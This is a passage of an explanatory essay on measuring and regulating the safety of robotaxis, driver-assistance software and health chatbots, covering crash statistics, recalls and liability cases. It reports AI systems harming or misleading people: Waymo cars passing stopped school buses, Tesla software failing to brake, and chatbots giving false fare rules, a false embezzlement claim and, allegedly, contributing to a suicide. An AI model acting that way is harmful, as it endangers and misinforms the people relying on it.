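According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, the company says that cars using Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes the software together with a driver who is supposed to correct it, so it can't show how the software would perform alone, as it must in a robotaxi.

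Crash rates also depend on the mix of roads. Motorhead reports that city driving made up 36% of the software's miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. Suppose people have 0.5 major crashes per million miles on highways and 2 in cities, and drive 70% of their miles in cities. Their overall rate is 1.55. A system exactly as safe as people on each kind of road, but with only 36% of its miles in cities, would have a rate of 1.04 and look a third safer.

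The same arithmetic weakens Motorhead's case that the software is getting worse. If city driving rose to 42% of the system's miles, its overall crash rate would rise by about 9% even if safety on each kind of road stayed the same. Motorhead also reports that airbag crashes rose by 186% in cities and 160% on highways over a year, but these are increases in the number of crashes, not crashes per mile, and drivers used the software more. A fair comparison would give crashes and miles for each kind of road, for cars of similar age.

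Tesla's robotaxis are more like Waymo's, but their record is very short. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles through September 2026. That is about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in the IIHS study, but companies have to report many minor bumps that drivers wouldn't report to the police. The IIHS found that 22% of the industry's reports were serious enough to be police-reportable. If the same share applies to Tesla, it has had about five such crashes. The 95% interval for five crashes is 0.8 to 5.8 per million miles, so Tesla's cars could be much safer than human drivers or noticeably worse. Applying the 22% to Tesla is also a guess, because the reporting rules for minor damage changed in 2025.

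It can also be unclear who was driving. A remote operator was steering in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, but the company reported that its software was engaged in all five. Two of the reports mentioned the remote operator only in the written description.

Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the others from public records. Jang instead compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Driverless cars had a smaller share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, and a much smaller share of their rear-end crashes involved hitting the car in front. This comparison can reveal what the software is good or bad at, but it can't replace mileage data, because a company's mix of crashes would stay the same if its cars crashed twice as often in every situation.

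Even when the mileage is known, someone has to read and classify the reports. Teoh and colleagues did this by hand and warned that it can't continue as fleets grow. The IIHS wants a better national system for collecting the data, and requiring every operator to report its miles would be an easy first step.

### Why answering systems have no such record

A health chatbot's developer can count conversations but doesn't know which answers people acted on or what happened to those people afterwards. A doctor who treats one of them may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The developer also has little legal reason to find out. Reed and colleagues note that when AI only analyses and presents information, responsibility stays with the people who decide what to do with it. NHTSA has a system for collecting reports of driverless crashes, but no system collects reports of harm after a chatbot's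 advice.

For a chatbot, the n in the 3/n rule is enormous, but d, the share of harms that anyone detects and connects to the system, is close to zero. A company could truthfully report no known serious injuries in a billion answers. If people traced only one in a million such injuries to the chatbot, that record would still be consistent with as many as one serious injury per 333 answers.

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because a patient who has a heart attack after taking a pill might have had one anyway. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how they compare the number of cases among people who took the drug with the number expected from the background rate. To allow for unreported cases, they may repeat the calculation assuming up to ten times as many cases as were reported. Voluntary reports alone can't provide a rate, and *Exploring the scientific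 underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites official guidance against using them that way. Press reports of chatbot disasters can't provide a rate either.

A usable measure for an answering system would need:

- A count of the conversations in which someone was deciding what to do, with emergencies counted separately. Questions asked out of curiosity would only dilute the rate.
- Follow-up of a random sample. With the users' consent, researchers could ask two weeks later what they did, and check medical records for serious outcomes.
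- A comparison group. A developer could release a new version to a random half of its users and compare the two halves, but that would only show whether the update helped. To learn whether the chatbot is better than its absence, some people have to do without it, as in the trial by Bean and colleagues.
- Several reviewers for each suspected injury. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers looked for harm from medical care. On average they recognised 65% of the true cases, but individuals ranged from 6% to 93%.

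Reviewers would also raise many false alarms. In the study, they correctly cleared 82% of the harmless cases on average. If 1% of 10,000 conversations led to harm, a reviewer with average scores would identify 65 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,782 of the others. Fewer than 4% of the flagged conversations would have led to harm. Reviewers might do better on easier cases, but a developer that relied on one opinion per case could overstate the harm many times over.

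Serious injuries may be too rare to measure directly. To show that fewer than one question in a million leads to a serious injury, researchers would have to follow three million questions and find no such injuries. They could get a useful answer sooner by counting dangerous decisions, such as delaying care because of the chatbot. If they followed 3,000 people with real emergencies and none delayed care for this reason, the true rate of such delays would probably be below one in 1,000.

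### Safe enough compared with what?

No statistic can settle how much risk is acceptable. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to do so. The company says it decides whether a release is safe enough through a separate safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. Anyone outside the company still has to choose a standard, and whether a car passes can depend on which one they choose.

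The average driver is the easiest standard to measure, because police records and mileage data already cover everyone. It suits a city that wants to know whether total injuries will fall. Jonathan Adkins, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo similarly cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars that are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would be less safe in a car that only matched it than driving themselves.

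Britain's Automated Vehicles Act therefore sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. Nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate has to be estimated. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which at most 53.5% of fatal crashes involved alcohol, distraction or fatigue. A crude adjustment is to remove that share from Waymo's 58 expected serious crashes, which leaves about 27. Waymo's three would still be a reduction of at least 68%, so it would probably meet this standard.

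The careful-driver standard also covers behaviour in particular situations. A careful driver doesn't pass a school bus with its stop arms out, even if she has rarely crashed. A regulator who adopts this standard can require a company to correct a dangerous driving habit even when its cars have an excellent overall record. Under the average-driver standard, the company could reply that its total number of crashes is still low.

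The safest available alternative is the most demanding standard, and it changes with time and place. For a passenger, it might be a train, or a person driving a new car with automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars narrow the gap only slightly. Professional drivers may be a harder test. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than New York's for-hire cars, but Andrew Miller says in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* that this is wrong. Waymo's published record contains no New York miles, so it can't settle the question.

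Under this standard, a robotaxi with half the average driver's crash rate would fail in a city where a competitor's rate was 90% lower than the average driver's, but could pass in a town with no competitor and no buses. The standard is sensible when a city is choosing between two operators, but it is a poor reason to ban the only service available, because most of the people who lose that service will go back to driving themselves.

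For a health chatbot, the alternative depends even more on the user. Someone who can call a nurse at any hour should expect the chatbot to do at least as well as the nurse. For someone who can't afford a doctor, the realistic alternative may be an internet search or their own judgment, and the chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues were no improvement on those. A developer claiming that its chatbot helps such people has to show that newer models do better.

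## Correcting failures and assigning responsibility

After a system hurts someone or nearly does, the operator must keep the fault from recurring, and a court or regulator may have to decide who pays. Both tasks depend on evidence that the operator usually holds, so the procedure starts with the data.

### What to do after a failure

1. Preserve the data. Save the sensor recordings, the software version, the settings and any messages to or from remote staff before anyone installs an update. For an answering system, save the whole conversation and the exact model that took part in it.
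2. Report the failure to the regulator, with complete recordings.
3. Decide whether to suspend the system, either everywhere or only in the conditions where the fault appears.
4. Fix the cause, and look for other causes that would lead to the same harm.
5. Verify the fix. Replay the event with the new software, vary the details, then count failures in real use. The people who wrote the fix shouldn't be the only ones to judge it.

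The decision to suspend comes before the fix because engineers may need weeks to find a cause. A partial suspension can take effect within a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its cars the same day at times and places where they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles while still working on a permanent fix.

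### Crash reports and software recalls

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The version in force from June 2025 gives them five days to report a serious crash, such as one where someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian. Companies with driverless cars must also report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

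A company can be penalized for an incomplete report. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its early reports on the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

The order covers only crashes. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the company doesn't have to report it.

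In a recall, the manufacturer files a public report stating the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the remedy, then repairs the vehicles free of charge. It can usually fix a software fault over the air, so the owner doesn't have to take the car to a garage. NHTSA can order a recall, but it has to investigate first and may have to defend the order in court, so most manufacturers file before NHTSA orders one.

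Tesla took about two years to update nearly all the cars in its Autopilot recall. Waymo, which owns its cars, repaired all those in its school-bus recall within 12 days, before it filed the recall report. The report was still useful because it put the defect on record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could drive on to make room because the software treated the car as being in the bus's way.

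| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the fault; a Waymo in Atlanta also drives around a bus as children get off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
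| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January, 25 March 2026 | Further incidents with school buses in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

NHTSA began with a single incident it had learned of from the news. It reasoned that cars driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere, and they had. Waymo eventually linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, with no collisions. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

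Austin found so many violations partly because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. A city without these cameras might have had as many violations without knowing about any of them.

The district said that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo told it about a software update. Some of those cars may not have had the final version yet, but that can't explain the incidents in 2026. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly, then drove on because a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The recall addressed a different fault. Talk1370, a local radio station, reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) that the NTSB had added the March incident to its investigation.

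#### Should Waymo have stopped?

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure they would obey the law. Waymo refused, Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. Waymo gave no reason in its public statement that December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

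There is a case for refusing. Human drivers also pass school buses, and five passed the same bus as the Waymo on 12 January. If Waymo's passengers had switched to ordinary taxis, children might have been no safer. Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

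In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. A firm comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed, and Waymo hasn't published its figures.

Even so, the district had the better argument. Waymo knew of a fault that endangered children and had no proof that it was gone. If school buses run for two hours each morning and afternoon, a pause would have taken the cars off the road for 20 of the week's 168 hours. Koopman also suggested less disruptive precautions, such as putting a safety driver in each car or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses. Routing would probably have protected more children than the district's proposal, since many bus stops are far from any school.

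He wants the decision to depend less on the company. A person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, so he proposes a points system that would ban a fleet from the road, or from driving in certain conditions, after repeated violations. A simple count would be unfair to a large fleet, which meets more buses in a week than most drivers do in a lifetime. It would work better to count points per thousand buses encountered and to set the limit before anybody knows which company will reach it.

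#### Did the fix work?

NHTSA's inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

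Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which the cars drove about 18 million miles, at two million a week. Suppose they then drove 88 million miles during the rest of the school year, as the fleet grew. If there were 10 incidents before the fix, the same rate would have produced about 49 afterwards. Fifteen incidents after the fix would be a majority of the 25 in total, but the rate would have fallen by 69%. Even so, cars would still be driving past children, and Waymo had told NHTSA that the problem was solved.

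Waymo's figure is also weak because the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. Waymo could instead use its own recordings to count every stopped school bus its cars met and every one they passed. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 buses in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below one in 1,000. This count would include failures from any cause, including wrong answers by remote agents, which a test of the corrected software would miss.

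Koopman had also suggested that the fault might be new in autumn 2025, in which case the miles driven on older software could not have predicted it. Waymo confirmed in its recall report that the fault was new. Its cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July, a month before the software release that caused the fault.

### Blaming the person at the wheel

Two years after the Tempe crash, prosecutors in Arizona charged Rafaela Vasquez, the driver of the Uber test car, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, which had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

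The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Its examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which operators had to interpret misleading instruments, and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose crew suddenly had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected.

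Vasquez only partly fits the description. She was responsible for a serious failure, watching a television show at the wheel, but Uber's decisions had left her as the last backup. Elish's idea explains the legal outcome better than it explains the crash, because several people's decisions contributed to the death and only Vasquez got a criminal record.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

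The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He accepted that he was responsible for watching the road. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and that restricting where Autopilot worked wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating.

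But the car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, and it neither gave an audible warning nor braked. According to Tesla's manual, the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", Tesla's penalty for ignoring attention warnings. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use.

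In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the breakdown of responsibility and damages).

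Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was still pending in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would leave Tesla owing about $170 million.

The case also shows why preserving data comes first. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

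The outcomes for Vasquez and Tesla are consistent, because a criminal court decides whether one person committed a crime, while a civil jury can divide responsibility. The civil approach suits supervised systems better. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that an organisation should be held responsible for harm when it knows of the risk and can control it. Tesla met both conditions, because it knew from its own records that McGee ignored warnings, and it could have locked him out for longer.

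### Moving responsibility to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving car that the government authorises to have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, prosecutors can't charge that person with offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over after a proper request. If nobody aboard has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

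Regulators will be able to fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and the Act makes it a crime to hide safety information from them. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The government has said it aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because neither was using an authorised self-driving car. A person who supervises driver assistance in Britain keeps all of a driver's legal duties, even when the software makes those duties hard to carry out. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to sell a very capable system as driver assistance and leave the legal risk with its customers.

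The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, apart from free and open-source software that people develop outside a business. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Three of its rules matter especially for single-task systems:

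- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a safety update.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a European court found Autopilot defective in a case like Benavides, Tesla would owe the whole compensation instead of 33%, though it could try to recover some of it from the driver.

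### When the harm comes from an answer

The rules for contained systems depend heavily on what the developer says its product is for. If a diagnostic program counts as a medical device, its maker must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, when it learns that the program may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA can also order a recall. A general chatbot that gives the same advice usually falls outside these rules. From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require annual reports on how often a service referred users to crisis help, but these figures don't measure how many people were harmed.

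A chatbot's developer can correct a bad answer for every user within a day, faster than Waymo updated its cars. But the developer usually decides alone whether to make the correction, and it files no public report of what was wrong, when it found out or how it checked the fix.

Courts have had trouble deciding whether an answer is a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a case against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still distinguishes software from information, so a European who follows a chatbot's bad advice may have to argue that the fault lay in the program rather than in the words it produced.

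Three North American cases suggest how such arguments may go:

- In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misdescribed the rules for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
- In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The host lost, partly because the journalist hadn't believed it.
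- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product so far as they concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused his death.

The claims that got furthest concerned a business that gave wrong information about its own service and the design of an app. Someone who delays going to hospital because of a single wrong answer would have a harder case, since they would need a record of the conversation and proof that they would otherwise have gone.

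### Does liability lead to better supervision?

Suppose a better attention monitor costs $50 a car and would prevent $100 of harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would install it, but one that paid for only 33%, Tesla's share of the blame in Benavides, would leave it out because installing it would save the developer only $33 in damages.

The share is often lower than that. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves, and in most American states a driver with two-thirds of the blame would collect nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Class actions are uncertain too. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has undone one over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

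Punitive damages can make up for the cases in which a company pays nothing. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, and the $243 million judgment is nearly twice that. Spread over the two million cars in the Autopilot recall, the judgment comes to about $120 a car, which might well pay for a better monitor.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such awards will make cars less safe. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that none of these was standard in 2019, that the last could cause false braking, and that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if adding one obliges them to add more. This objection would be serious for automatic emergency braking, which prevents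 crashes, but it is much weaker for partial automation because the IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents them.

Liability could also lead companies to add warnings that shift blame to the user without helping anyone pay attention. Benavides gives companies a reason not to rely on such warnings, since the 23 strikeouts were good evidence that the warnings there didn't work. But because records like these can be used against a company, the case also gives companies a reason to record less. Regulators should therefore require the records.

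Courts are too slow to correct faults in vehicles that are still on the road. The Benavides crash happened in 2019, and the appeal was still open seven years later. Suspensions and recalls have to correct those faults, while the threat of a large verdict can influence the next design. That threat would be more effective if a company that names a human supervisor as its safeguard had to show, from tests with ordinary users, how many errors they catch in the time they have. Uber could not have shown this because it rarely checked on its drivers.
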